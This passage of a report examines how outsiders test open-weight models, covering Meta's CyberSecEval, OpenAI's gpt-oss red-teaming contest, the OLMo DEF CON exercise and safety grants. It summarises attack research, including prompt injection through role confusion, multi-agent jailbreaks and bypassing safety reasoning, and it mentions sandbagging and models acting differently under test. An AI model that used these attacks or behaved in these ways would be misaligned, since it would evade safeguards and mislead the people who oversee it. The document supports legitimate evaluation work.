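Wan and colleagues acknowledged the result in version 3 a month later but left the use of better tools to future work. Their own exploit scores still came from plain prompts, and Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model, scored 22% or 23% higher than GPT-4 Turbo. In 85 runs, they also had four models attempt a simulated ransomware attack on a Windows computer. The models could scan the network but failed to exploit what they found. The researchers rated the risk as low but acknowledged that they had not tried more advanced prompting and that a skilled attacker might do better.

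### The hacking study with Meta employees

Version 3 included an experiment on whether Llama 3 405B helps people hack. All 62 participants were Meta employees who had volunteered. Half were experts in attacking computer systems. The other half, whom the researchers called novices, had technical backgrounds but no such expertise.

Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice computer using a search engine, then an hour on a different computer using both a search engine and an unmoderated version of Llama. Wan and colleagues randomized which computer came first, but the hour with Llama always came second, so practice may have improved participants' performance in that hour. Some sessions also ran late, which may have worsened it.

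An attack had four phases: scanning the network, finding a weakness, using it to get in, and taking full control. The novices completed 32 phases without Llama and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. The experts completed 6% fewer with Llama. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for the novices and 0.75 for the experts). If Llama had no effect, chance would still produce a difference at least as large as the novices' about a third of the time. No novice took full control of a computer in either hour.

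The researchers described Llama's benefit as negligible, but a study this small could easily miss a useful one. They acknowledge that it could detect only large effects. A standard approximation for their statistical test shows roughly how large. The novices completed 71 phases in total, so the smallest effect that the study had an 80% chance of detecting is:

ln(r) = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84) / √71 ≈ 0.66, so r ≈ 1.9

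Here r is the novices' rate of completing phases with Llama divided by their rate without it. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. For the study to have that chance of detecting an effect, Llama would have had to nearly double the novices' rate. If the true effect was a 22% increase, a study of this size would miss it about seven times out of eight. These figures are rough because the formula treats every phase as a separate trial.

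The researchers were more careful in their appendix, where they wrote that nobody could soundly conclude whether the novices' improvement came from Llama, chance or bias. They also noted that Meta employees may not resemble typical attackers and that both practice computers were easy targets. In a survey afterward, 22 of the 31 novices said they had learned faster or more efficiently with Llama. The experiment is good evidence that the model did not turn novices into capable hackers within an hour, but weak evidence against a smaller benefit, which could still matter if many people used the model.

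### What audits found in the insecure-code test

Outside researchers have criticized the insecure-code items more than any other part of CyberSecEval. In *CWEVAL*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University ran Meta's detector on 1,916 samples from the benchmark that were supposed to be insecure, and it flagged only 562 (29%). They attributed this to syntax errors and missing parts in the samples, though Meta had described the detector as able to handle incomplete code. If the audit is right, a model could often reproduce the original insecure code and still pass.

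This does not directly contradict Meta's finding that the detector caught 79% of insecure answers, because Meta checked code that models had written, while Peng and colleagues checked the samples Meta had used to make the test. Still, the gap is large enough that the 79% figure needs an independent check on current models' answers.

Peng and colleagues also objected to the written instructions, which came from a language model and were often vague. The test doesn't check whether the resulting code works, so a model can pass by writing secure code that doesn't work. *SeCodePLT* (2024) adds that the detector often flags harmless code as insecure because it doesn't see the rest of the program, and that nobody had confirmed that every item involved security. Both groups were introducing rival benchmarks, so they had a reason to stress the faults in Meta's.

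Other static analyzers have similar problems. In an example from Peng and colleagues, one analyzer flags an unsafe check of a web address but misses the same check when the expected address is first stored in a variable. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports a manual review of 44 code samples in which three analyzers each missed vulnerabilities in 12 to 19 samples and raised many false alarms. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), the flags were barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code. These results don't measure the accuracy of Meta's detector, but they make it harder to rely on any test that uses static analysis alone.

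Meta does not appear to have replied to the audits of its insecure-code items. The detector used in Meta's test also powers Code Shield, a filter Meta recommends for blocking insecure code. A model behind Code Shield should do very well on the test, because the filter blocks the code that the test would flag. Insecure code that the detector's rules miss would get past both the filter and the test.

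### Version 4 tests defensive skills

The new tests in version 4 measure whether AI can help defenders. Meta would like high scores on these tests because they help promote its model, whereas on tests of danger it would like low scores, which are reassuring.

Meta (2025) introduced AutoPatchBench, a set of 136 real bugs in C and C++ programs. Other people's software found the bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program large amounts of random input until it crashes. A model has to write a patch to repair each bug. The benchmark then runs the repaired program, which avoids the main weakness of the insecure-code test.

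In Meta's trial on 113 of the simpler bugs, the models' patches stopped the original crash about 60% of the time. But a patch can stop a crash by deleting the feature that caused it. Meta therefore fuzzed each repaired program for another ten minutes and compared its internal state with that of a version a person had repaired. Only 5% to 11% of the bugs had a patch that passed every check.

Even that range may be too high. Security experts examined 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived the extra fuzzing. The automatic comparison approved 12 of them, but the experts accepted only five. The comparison did not reject any patch that the experts considered correct, so it works well for discarding bad repairs, but a person still has to check the patches it approves. Meta published these errors along with the benchmark.

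Meta developed the other part of version 4 with the security company CrowdStrike. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) contains 609 questions about how malicious programs behave and 588 about reports on hacking groups. A model must choose every correct option and no wrong ones, so random guessing would score about 1% to 2%. The models answered 23% to 34% of the malware questions correctly and 43% to 53% of the questions about reports.

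Llama models drafted most of the questions, and security experts checked and edited each one. Deason and colleagues explain that other companies' terms of use prevented them from using those companies' models. They warn that using Llama could inflate its scores, since a model may do better on questions written by a related model. Careful editing reduces this risk, but a better check would be to write a second set of questions with another company's model and see whether the rankings change.

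### Who uses the benchmark now?

Outsiders were still using CyberSecEval in 2025. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) presents a group of small security models and tests them on the threat-report questions, but leaves out the malware questions because they were too long for the models. *aiXamine* (2025), which describes a platform for testing AI safety and security, compares its own secure-coding tests with CyberSecEval 3. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* reviews four popular security benchmarks, including versions 3 and 4, though the company, which sells security products, argues that the field still isn't measuring what matters to defenders.

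It is less clear who uses the benchmark in late 2026. Part of it was saturated by 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo, using Google's tools, got a perfect score on the buffer overflow tests. The version 4 questions were far from saturated in 2025, but Deason and colleagues had not yet tested GPT-5 or Claude 4, and models have improved a great deal since. There do not seem to be published scores for the current leading models that would show whether those questions are saturated now.

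The latest clear sign of maintenance is from November 2025, when Meta and CrowdStrike revised their paper. Microsoft's security staff had reported a bug in the code for the malware questions, and the authors had corrected the code and the results. It is unclear whether Meta has maintained the benchmark in 2026. The published code would still work without Meta's support, but someone else would have to add harder questions.

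### What publication can and can't correct

Microsoft's bug report, Google's rerun and Columbia's audit were possible because Meta had published its tests. Publishing them also made it harder for Meta to present its results selectively. For example, Meta reported that Llama 3 405B wrote slightly more insecure code than GPT-4 Turbo, and anyone with access to both models can check this.

Publishing a test lets developers train their models on its questions. Meta suggests using the AutoPatchBench tools to reward models during training. This may produce models that are better at repairing software, but a high score would then be weaker evidence that a model can fix bugs unlike those in the benchmark. Private tests such as Irregular's avoid this problem, but outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

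Meta's remaining advantages come from the decisions it makes before anyone else sees the test. It chose which risks to measure, and it gave models few tools on the hacking tests, where low scores suited Meta. There is no sign that it did this to make Llama look safe. Rival models faced the same conditions, so comparisons between models may still be fair. But "no riskier than its rivals" is a weak standard if every model's scores are too low. Meta released only the automated parts of version 3. An outsider would have to recruit and supervise dozens of people to repeat the experiment that Meta ran on its employees.

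Meta also controlled the timing. It published version 2 on the day it launched Llama 3, and version 3 on the day it launched Llama 3.1, which includes the 405B model. Google's rerun appeared in June 2024, two months after Llama 3 became available to download. It could improve the next test, but it was too late to affect the decision to release those weights. To affect that decision, an outside team would have needed the model and the tests before the launch, with enough time to try better tools.

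## What did OpenAI's $500,000 contest to find flaws in gpt-oss produce?

OpenAI's contest let outsiders choose their own methods for finding flaws in gpt-oss-20b and offered prizes for what they found, whereas Meta wrote most of the tests for its own models. The contest opened on August 5, 2025, the day OpenAI released the weights, and ran for three weeks. It drew about 600 submissions, and one winning team found a flaw that also affected OpenAI's commercial models. No public record shows that OpenAI has fixed any of the reported flaws in gpt-oss itself.

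### How the contest worked

The contest ran on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. The contest page, *Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), by Sculley, Marks and Howard, listed ten prizes of $50,000 each. Teams could have up to five members and enter once, Turkmenportal (2025) reported, and each entry could describe up to five flaws. Entrants had to explain how they found each flaw and supply their prompts and the model's replies in a form that let others reproduce the result.

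Judges scored each flaw from 0 to 10 on five scales: how severe the harm was, how many people it could affect, how new the flaw was, how easily others could reproduce it, and how much others could learn from the method. They also graded the clarity of the whole entry. The contest listed nine topics of interest, including deception, sabotage, leaks of private data, and sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test.

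OpenAI set the scoring rules, and three of the seven judges worked there: D. Sculley, Jason Wolfe and Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders. The other four were Samuel Marks of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Joseph Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

The contest targeted gpt-oss-20b rather than the larger and more capable gpt-oss-120b. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the larger one, so far more people could take part. Entrants could study the weights, but the rules did not allow them to retrain the model, which excluded fine-tuning it to remove its safeguards. OpenAI had tested that attack itself before the release. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), the company's staff fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b on biology and cybersecurity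 data and found that the result stayed below the company's threshold for "high" capability. Three outside expert groups reviewed the method.

### How many people took part

The best estimates are that the contest drew about 5,900 participants and slightly more than 600 submissions. They are based on *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, whose researchers did well in the contest. A participant's saved copy of the contest page shows 5,555 entrants and 207 submissions, but it still gives the date for announcing the winners as an estimate, so its count is probably from before many teams had submitted their work. Holistic AI (2025), a company on one of the winning teams, describes the 600 as both submissions and teams, which fits the limit of one entry per team.

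Six hundred teams of up to five would include at most 3,000 people, so at least about half of those who signed up never submitted anything. The prize money averages about $830 per submission, but ten teams shared all of it, so a typical team had roughly a one-in-sixty chance of winning any.

### What the judges rewarded

Charles Ye and Jasmine Cui, two independent researchers, won a prize for showing that gpt-oss-20b can misidentify who wrote the text it reads. A chatbot receives the user's message, any web pages it has opened and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Markers divide the stream and indicate how far the model should trust each part. Ye and Cui found that gpt-oss-20b relies more on a passage's style than on its marker, so it can mistake someone else's text for its own reasoning and act on it.

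They developed the entry into a paper with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with 0% to 4% of the requests when the team sent them plainly or with standard jailbreaks. When the team exploited the flaw, both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, one of OpenAI's commercial models, complied with more than 80%. Three versions of GPT-5 complied with 17% to 52%.

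The attack worked without access to the weights, but researchers needed them to explain it. They put the same web text inside each of five markers and trained a linear probe to identify the marker from the model's activations. They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening. Even when the markers attributed the whole conversation to the user, the probe gave passages written in the style of the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being the model's reasoning. The probe also predicted which attacks would work. Among 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% where the probe measured the least confusion to 90% where it measured the most. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run this experiment on o4-mini or GPT-5, so an open model helped outsiders explain a weakness in closed ones.

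A second winning team, from University College London and Holistic AI, looked for flaws that appear when gpt-oss-20b works as an agent, using tools and passing tasks to other copies of itself. In *Mind the Gap*, Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues (2025) began with 38 harmful requests that the model refused when asked directly. Their attacks on the model alone succeeded for 15 of these requests. They then built a system of six agents to analyze a shop's sales and attacked it at 29 points in its work. Some requests that had failed against the model alone succeeded against this system.

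But the comparison favored the attacks on agents. Each attack on the model alone had four rounds to improve, while the attacks on agents had five rounds and 29 places to try. Some of the "agent-only" flaws may therefore result from the extra attempts. Holistic AI also sells software for overseeing AI agents, so the finding helps its business.

Shuo Chen's team at the Munich center finished in the top 20 with work on models that reason about whether a request is safe before answering. The later paper, *Strong but Brittle* (2025), reports that simple manipulations can bypass this reasoning, with success rates above 90% on gpt-oss across five benchmarks. The same weakness appeared in Qwen3, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1, open-weight models from three other companies.

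Nils Durner, a blogger who received an honorable mention, studied how gpt-oss's refusals change with the social tone of a request, whether the model leaks documents it has retrieved, and whether it behaves differently when it seems to be under test. The judges praised his work on the last question. Durner later wrote in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* that one chart in his entry had used the wrong baseline for the leak experiment, which reversed the direction of the effect. His results also varied widely between runs and between the companies hosting the model, and he thought it was hard to draw definite conclusions about gpt-oss.

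Durner deserves credit for the correction, but it is also a reason to be cautious about the other entries. The timetable gave the seven judges 16 days to review 600 entries, each of which could contain up to five flaws to reproduce. Even if only one judge read each entry, each judge would have had about 86 to read.

| Class of flaw | Entry by | Result | Other models affected | Later paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
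| Confusion about who is speaking | Ye and Cui | Winner | gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini, GPT-5 | Yes, 2026 |
| Flaws in agents that don't show in the model alone | University College London and Holistic AI | Winner | Company reports checks on other models but doesn't name them | Yes, 2025 |
| Safety reasoning that is easy to bypass | Chen's team | Top 20 | Qwen3, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 | Yes, 2025 |
| Refusals that vary with tone; different behavior under test | Durner | Honorable mention | None reported | Technical report announced |

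### What happened after the prizes

OpenAI held an online symposium in October 2025. Sculley and Marks gave talks, and fifteen teams presented their work, according to Durner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*. OpenAI had promised to publish a report and an open set of test questions based on the findings it confirmed. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published either.

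OpenAI does not appear to have released a corrected version of gpt-oss. The gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers are based on gpt-oss but do not fix the chat model's flaws.

In an account of their work for general readers, Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models now mostly resist their attack. They believe the models do this by treating their own reasoning as suspect, not by learning to recognize who is speaking, and they consider that a safety problem too. If a model does not reliably act on its written reasoning, people who read that reasoning to monitor the model learn less from it.

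*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models and reports that its attacks succeed up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones. This fits a general improvement in defenses, but it is unclear whether the contest contributed. The improvement could have happened without it, and OpenAI has not said publicly which changes, if any, came from the entries.

### Does a prize for new flaws neglect old ones?

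Jen Weedon, who formerly led red teaming at the game company Niantic, criticized the contest two days after it opened. In *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (2025), she argued that searching for undiscovered flaws can draw attention away from known harms, such as sexual images of children, misinformation, unhealthy attachments to chatbots, and poorer performance in some languages. She asked who decides which risks deserve attention, and wanted OpenAI to explain how it would act on the findings. Without that explanation, she wrote, outsiders could not tell whether the contest was real safety work or "accountability theater".

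The scoring rules support part of her argument. Suppose one team shows that the model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili, a known kind of weakness that could seriously harm millions of people. Another discovers a completely new kind of flaw that would cause moderate harm to a few thousand. If the judges simply added the five scores, the result might be:

| Flaw | Severity | Breadth | Novelty | Reproducibility | Method | Total |
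|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known weakness in Swahili | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 22 |
| New flaw in a rare situation | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 29 |

The new flaw scores higher, although the known one does far more harm. Without the points for novelty and method, the known flaw would lead 20 to 14. A team that wanted the prize money therefore had good reason not to pursue the Swahili problem.

A contest needs some rule against repetition, or it will pay people to copy one another. Several ways around gpt-oss-20b's safeguards became public while the contest was running. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), a paper connected with the contest, used three of them as the baseline its own findings had to beat. OpenAI also didn't need to pay for reports of flaws it already knew about. Weedon wanted to know whether OpenAI was fixing those flaws, which the promised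 report could have shown.

The contest also helped outside researchers a good deal. It paid two unaffiliated people $50,000, and they later published a paper about flaws in OpenAI's commercial products. Tom's Hardware (2026) covered the paper for a general audience. Entries stayed private only until the deadline, and Holistic AI's announcement links to its team's full account on Kaggle, so the researchers had control over publication. Weedon herself praised OpenAI for inviting the public to take part.

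The list of topics does not seem to have limited entrants much. It emphasized models that have their own goals and might deceive people or sabotage their work, but all four entries described above dealt at least partly with the older problem of getting a model to do what it should refuse. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, a 2025 paper that cites the contest, took up the language gap that Weedon thought the contest would neglect. But four commended entries can't show what the other teams worked on, or which flaws people ignored because they expected a low score.

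*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence from an experiment in which the same AI attacker received 45 versions of its instructions and made 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both produced more successful attacks than moderately specific ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. The wording of a contest can therefore change its results, at least when the attacker is a machine. The experiment did not test prizes, which might matter more to people than wording does.

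### The OLMo exercise at DEF CON

An earlier contest shows more directly what happens when prizes change. In August 2024, visitors to DEF CON, a large hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested OLMo, an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. Fortune (2024) reported that the organizers also wanted to develop a process for reporting flaws in AI, like the one for ordinary software. In two days, 495 participants submitted 200 reports and earned $7,400, according to *To Err is AI* by McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for the Allen Institute or helped judge the reports.

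| | OpenAI contest | OLMo exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Target | gpt-oss-20b | OLMo with WildGuard, a safety classifier |
| What counted as a flaw | A new vulnerability or harmful behavior | Behavior that contradicted the model's documentation |
| Judges | Seven people, three from OpenAI | Staff of the developer and of its partner, UL Research Institutes |
| Prizes | Ten of $50,000 | Mostly $50 or $500 each |
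| Public response by the developer | No announced fix to gpt-oss | Changes to the documentation during the event |

The OLMo judges were less independent of the developer than OpenAI's panel, but they sat in the same room as the participants and discussed reports with them. Volunteers also helped participants argue their case, while OpenAI's entrants submitted finished work and waited for the results.

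The OLMo organizers also recorded every prompt and reply, so nobody could present only the model's failures. Most participants reached the model through a website, even though its weights were public. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked some of the tools such testing requires. Entrants in OpenAI's contest could run their own copies, which gave them more freedom but also allowed the differences between hosts that troubled Durner.

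At first, many DEF CON participants submitted a single prompt that had produced a bad reply. The judges rejected most of these because one failure doesn't show a pattern. According to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*, after half a day they raised the main bounty tenfold to $500 and added a $50 payment for a good single example. Participants then submitted many single jailbreaks, and the judges stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. This frustrated one security engineer who had relied on such prompts, but the new payments led him to start collecting evidence of broader failures within a day. He earned $2,350.

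Despite the prices, most reports still concerned ways around the safety classifier, although participants could have challenged any claim in the documentation. A policy researcher challenged the claim that OLMo supported all common uses by showing that it readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges added a statement that OLMo was not meant for legal advice.

That change did not alter the weights, so OLMo could still give bad legal advice. McGregor and colleagues expected the reports to improve later versions of the model and its classifier. In the meantime, they published a comparison of the documentation before and after the event, showing each change the reports had led to.

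## What do grants and free computing credits for open-model research pay for?

Unlike OpenAI's contest, which paid people after they had found something, grants provide money before the work starts, so they suit studies that are too expensive to attempt for a small chance of a prize. But much of the money and credits that developers of open-weight models give away has little to do with finding flaws. Thinking Machines' 2026 grants are for safety research, Google's credits for Gemma are for academic work of many kinds, and nearly all of Meta's Llama grants have gone to people building something with the model.

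### Thinking Machines' safety grants

On August 24, 2026, shortly after publishing the weights of its models Inkling and Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits on Tinker, its training service. It suggested seven directions:

- training models to be better at cyberdefense without making them much better at attacks
- building classifiers that find hazardous material in training data
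- designing safeguards that survive further training
- explaining why training on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behavior broadly
- detecting reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted
- estimating the most harm a modified model could do, and how much of that harm is new
- forecasting risk

The first three of the seven topics would help Thinking Machines publish its own models more safely. Most of the seven also depend on fine-tuning, which the company sells through Tinker. It says it will consider other topics, but it asks for safety projects that Tinker credits could speed up, so a study that needs no training is a poor fit.

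Applicants had until September 25 to send a one-page summary and the researchers' CVs, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grants*. The company promised to review proposals within a week. It judges them on their relevance to the safety of open or closed models, their chance of success, whether a proposed test measures what it is meant to, and how easily others could reuse the method. Projects can last six months, with scheduled check-ins.

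Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) gives the company sole discretion in selecting recipients. The terms exclude the company's staff and government employees, except those at accredited academic institutions, so the staff of a government testing institute could not apply. As of early December 2026, Thinking Machines does not appear to have named any recipients.

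The terms encourage grantees to publish and require an open license. But if the work uses or is based on anything the company supplied, or mentions the company, the researcher must send the company a copy and wait for written approval before publishing. This probably covers almost every paper the grants will support, since describing the methods accurately would mean naming Tinker. The terms set no deadline for the company's answer and don't limit its reasons for refusing.

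Thinking Machines' standard terms allow it to read a draft paper and block its publication, whereas the pharmacist's sponsor in the earlier example could only read her draft. The company may only want to protect its name and trade secrets, and there is no sign that it has blocked a paper. A university can also negotiate a separate agreement that overrides the standard terms. Google, by comparison, asks researchers who use its cloud credits to acknowledge the credits in their papers, and supplies a sample sentence.

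Thinking Machines gets a permanent license to use the results, including to train its models, but doesn't claim to own them. This is less of a concern because the required open license gives everyone else broad rights too, and a sponsor should be able to use a finding to fix its model.

### How credits differ from cash

Tinker credits tie the work to Thinking Machines' service and can't pay for people, such as two pharmacists to grade answers or a student. They expire after twelve months, and grantees can't exchange them for money. The company also won't cover overhead, the share of a grant that many universities charge for buildings and administration. But its grants for work on interactive AI, which were open to applications in May and June 2026, offer $100,000 in cash and $25,000 in credits, according to the listing site Granted AI.

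Tinker runs a researcher's short script on many chips at once, which otherwise takes highly specialized skills, as SiliconANGLE (2025) explained. It offers only one way of changing a model, called LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights W, the corrected table is:

W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Training adjusts only the numbers in two smaller tables, B and A. At Tinker's default setting, B has 4,096 rows and 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns, so together they contain 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W.

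*Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines' own research found that LoRA usually works as well as full fine-tuning, and that a team at Hugging Face reproduced the result. LoRA is not suited to training on very large amounts of text. A researcher studying hazardous training data could therefore use Tinker to test whether fine-tuning restores a dangerous ability to an existing model, but couldn't train a new model from scratch on filtered text. LoRA is also a limited test of safeguards. An attacker with a private copy of the model can change every weight, so a safeguard that survives LoRA might still fail against full fine-tuning.

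The company also decides which models the credits can pay for. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists Inkling, gpt-oss, Nvidia's Nemotron and models from several Chinese developers. It does not list Gemma, so a grantee can't use the credits to fine-tune Gemma and then examine the result with Gemma Scope. Tinker retired its Llama models in June 2026. Most of the Nemotron models were half price for a limited time, so a grant would buy more computing on those than on others of a similar size.

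Using a sponsor's servers can also let the sponsor see unfinished work. Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allows the company to review customers' activity and uploads, automatically or by hand, to check that they follow the rules. The company promises not to train on their data. The rules forbid using Tinker in ways the company considers harmful, as well as "benchmarking or competitive analysis of the Service". Since the terms define the company's services to include its models, the ban on benchmarking, read literally, could cover a safety benchmark of Inkling. Thinking Machines is unlikely to enforce this against people it has invited to do such work, but a grantee who plans to remove a model's safeguards would be wise to get written permission.

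Huynh notes that grantees can download a model they fine-tuned on the service and run it elsewhere, though they would have to rewrite their training code to continue training it there.

### What $50,000 buys

Huynh's example of a small fine-tuning job uses 50 million training tokens, or about 10,000 to 15,000 examples repeated several times. A safety study must also test the fine-tuned model, which might mean generating 20,000 answers of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. At Tinker's published prices in late 2026, one run on gpt-oss-20b would cost $19.80 for training (50 million tokens at $0.396 per million) and $4.50 for the answers (10 million tokens at $0.45 per million), or $24.30 in total.

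| Model | Total parameters | Cost of one run | Runs for $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | $24 | About 2,050 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | $45 | About 1,100 |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | $101 | About 495 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | $327 | About 150 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $1,850 | 27 |

Processing the prompts and storing the models would add a little to the cost. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, would cost more because the model generates many answers during training. Prices can also change during a grant. In July 2026, Tinker raised its prices by about 10% for training and about 50% for generated text.

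For small models, $50,000 in credits is worth much less than $50,000 in cash. Huynh estimates that a job on an 8-billion-parameter model that cost $20 on Tinker before the July increase would cost about $4.55 on a rented chip. At that ratio, the full grant buys as much computing as about $11,000 in cash. The estimate assumes that the researcher has working code and keeps the chip busy. Huynh works for Beam, which rents out chips and competes with Tinker, but he also says Tinker is the better choice for very large models, which need many connected machines.

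The case for the grants therefore depends mostly on large models. Suppose three university researchers want to know how easily someone could train Inkling to help with cyberattacks. If they try once and fail, they learn little, because an attacker could succeed with more data or different settings. So they test three kinds of attack, five amounts of training data and three training speeds, and repeat each combination three times to see how much the results vary by chance. These 135 runs would cost about $44,200. The results could show how quickly the model's ability grows with more data and whether it levels off.

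Few university departments could pay for this themselves. At two bytes per parameter, Inkling's weights alone would fill 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the group would need someone who could make the chips work together. General research credits wouldn't cover much either. Google's *Application guidelines* for its cloud credits allow up to $5,000 for faculty members and $1,000 for PhD students, enough for 15 and three runs respectively at Tinker's prices. Without a larger grant, the group would probably study a much smaller model and have to guess whether the results apply to Inkling. A larger grant would let the group test Inkling itself, but Inkling's developer would have to approve the paper.

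### Google's credits for Gemma

Google has offered academics credits for work with Gemma more than once. AI News reported that when Google launched Gemma 3 in March 2025, it gave researchers four weeks to apply for $10,000 in Google Cloud credits. Google's *Gemma Open Models* page describes an earlier round that had closed. Google does not appear to have held a round for Gemma 4.

These credits restrict researchers less than Tinker's do, because Google Cloud rents out general-purpose computers, which researchers can use for full fine-tuning or to read a model's activations. The credits also have a broader purpose. *Awarded Google's Gemma Academic Program*, a post by one recipient, describes $5,000 in credits for experiments that might help explain the cognitive abilities of language models. Such experiments could reveal a flaw, though they aren't designed to find one. Google does not seem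 to have published a list of recipients, so outsiders can't count how many examined Gemma's safety.

Google Research has also offered up to $100,000 for academic projects that use Gemini and Gemma to improve computing systems. The program's aims were efficiency, sustainability and security, but "security" referred to computing infrastructure. Applications for that round closed in 2024.

### Who received Meta's Llama grants?

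Meta has published descriptions of what its awards paid for. The first Llama Impact Grants opened in October 2023 and drew more than 800 applications. Meta's *Announcing the inaugural Llama Impact Grant and Llama Impact Innovation Award recipients* (2024) lists three winners of $500,000, a runner-up that received $300,000, and 11 winners of smaller awards, each worth up to $35,000 and matched with advertising credits. Meta's *Fostering Innovation and Economic Opportunity* (2025) lists ten recipients from the second round, who shared more than $1.5 million.

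The count below sorts awards into three categories based on Meta's descriptions. An award counts as scrutiny if the description mentions testing, attacking or auditing a model to find safety or security flaws. It counts as a safety measure if the project aims to make AI systems safer but the description doesn't mention looking for flaws. Everything else counts as building with Llama, including scientific research that uses Llama as a tool.

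| Round | Awards | Scrutiny | Safety measure | Building with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grants, 2024 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Innovation awards, 2024 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Second grants, 2025 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 25 | 0 | 1 | 24 |

The exception is a project by AIM Intelligence, which trained Llama on Korean data to improve how AI systems handle hate speech and sensitive topics in Korean. Such work normally involves some testing, so it would count as scrutiny under a looser rule. Even then, the project received at most $35,000 of roughly $3.7 million, or about 1%.

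The other 24 include a chatbot for farmers, a system for matching cancer patients to clinical trials, a robotic pharmacy and a hurricane-warning app. Many of these projects are useful, and Meta never said the grants were for finding flaws. Meta's rules for the second round required every proposal to show how it would use Llama 3.1 to address a social problem, so a team that wanted to show that Llama was unsafe would have struggled to qualify.

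People who build products may still discover flaws in the model. Jacaranda Health, the runner-up in the first round, runs a text-message service with an AI help desk for new and expectant mothers in Kenya, Ghana and Eswatini. Its staff might notice bad medical advice in Swahili long before a safety laboratory in California does. Meta's short descriptions may understate what recipients learned about the model, but they don't mention any arrangement for reporting flaws or give evidence that recipients shared what they learned.

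A separate 2025 round for Africa drew more than 1,000 applications for five grants of $20,000 each, according to Data Science Africa (2025), Meta's partner in the program. The count excludes this round, but the three winners that TechRound described were also building products, including a translation service for more than 60 African languages. Meta does not appear to have held a Llama round in 2026. Its impact grants that year, nearly $2 million for 30 organizations, were for projects that use its AI glasses (Meta, 2026).

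Meta launched the Llama Defenders Program in April 2025 to give selected partners tools against fraud and cyberattacks. Meta's *Enabling AI Defenders* describes a detector for AI-generated speech, which the customer-service company Zendesk uses to spot callers who may be impersonating a customer or an executive. Another tool labels sensitive documents so that a company can stop people from sharing them. The program protects organizations from people who misuse AI, but Meta doesn't say that it asks partners to look for flaws in Llama, and it mentions no cash grants or open application process.

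### Company money that someone else hands out

Neither OpenAI nor Nvidia appears to have a standing grant program for finding flaws in its open-weight models. OpenAI has put $7.5 million into the Alignment Project, according to Cummings (2026), *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also contributed. UK AISI, a government body, runs the project and announced its first 60 grants in 2026. The AI Safety Fund is similar, with more than $10 million from leading developers and charitable funders. One of its grants paid for University of Illinois tests of the cybersecurity risks of AI agents, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

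These funds cover AI safety in general, so they may pay for little work on any particular open-weight model. But a researcher who criticizes one contributor's model doesn't depend on that company alone for the next grant. Charitable money can also pay for computing without tying the researcher to a developer's program. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* set aside about $40 million for grants, from quick ones for API credits to funding for new research organizations.

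## How much scrutiny do open models get without a sponsored program?

Most developers of open-weight models offer outsiders no grants, prizes or research tools, but outsiders examine many of these models anyway. Government institutes have tested several Chinese models, and researchers with little more than the weights have made some of the best-known discoveries in AI safety.

### Which current models have a program?

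The table covers eleven model families as of December 5, 2026. It counts research tools, safety classifiers, prizes and grants that the developer offered to outsiders. "None known" means only that the developer does not seem to have publicized any.

| Model | Developer | Released | Program for this model | Examples of the developer's other programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
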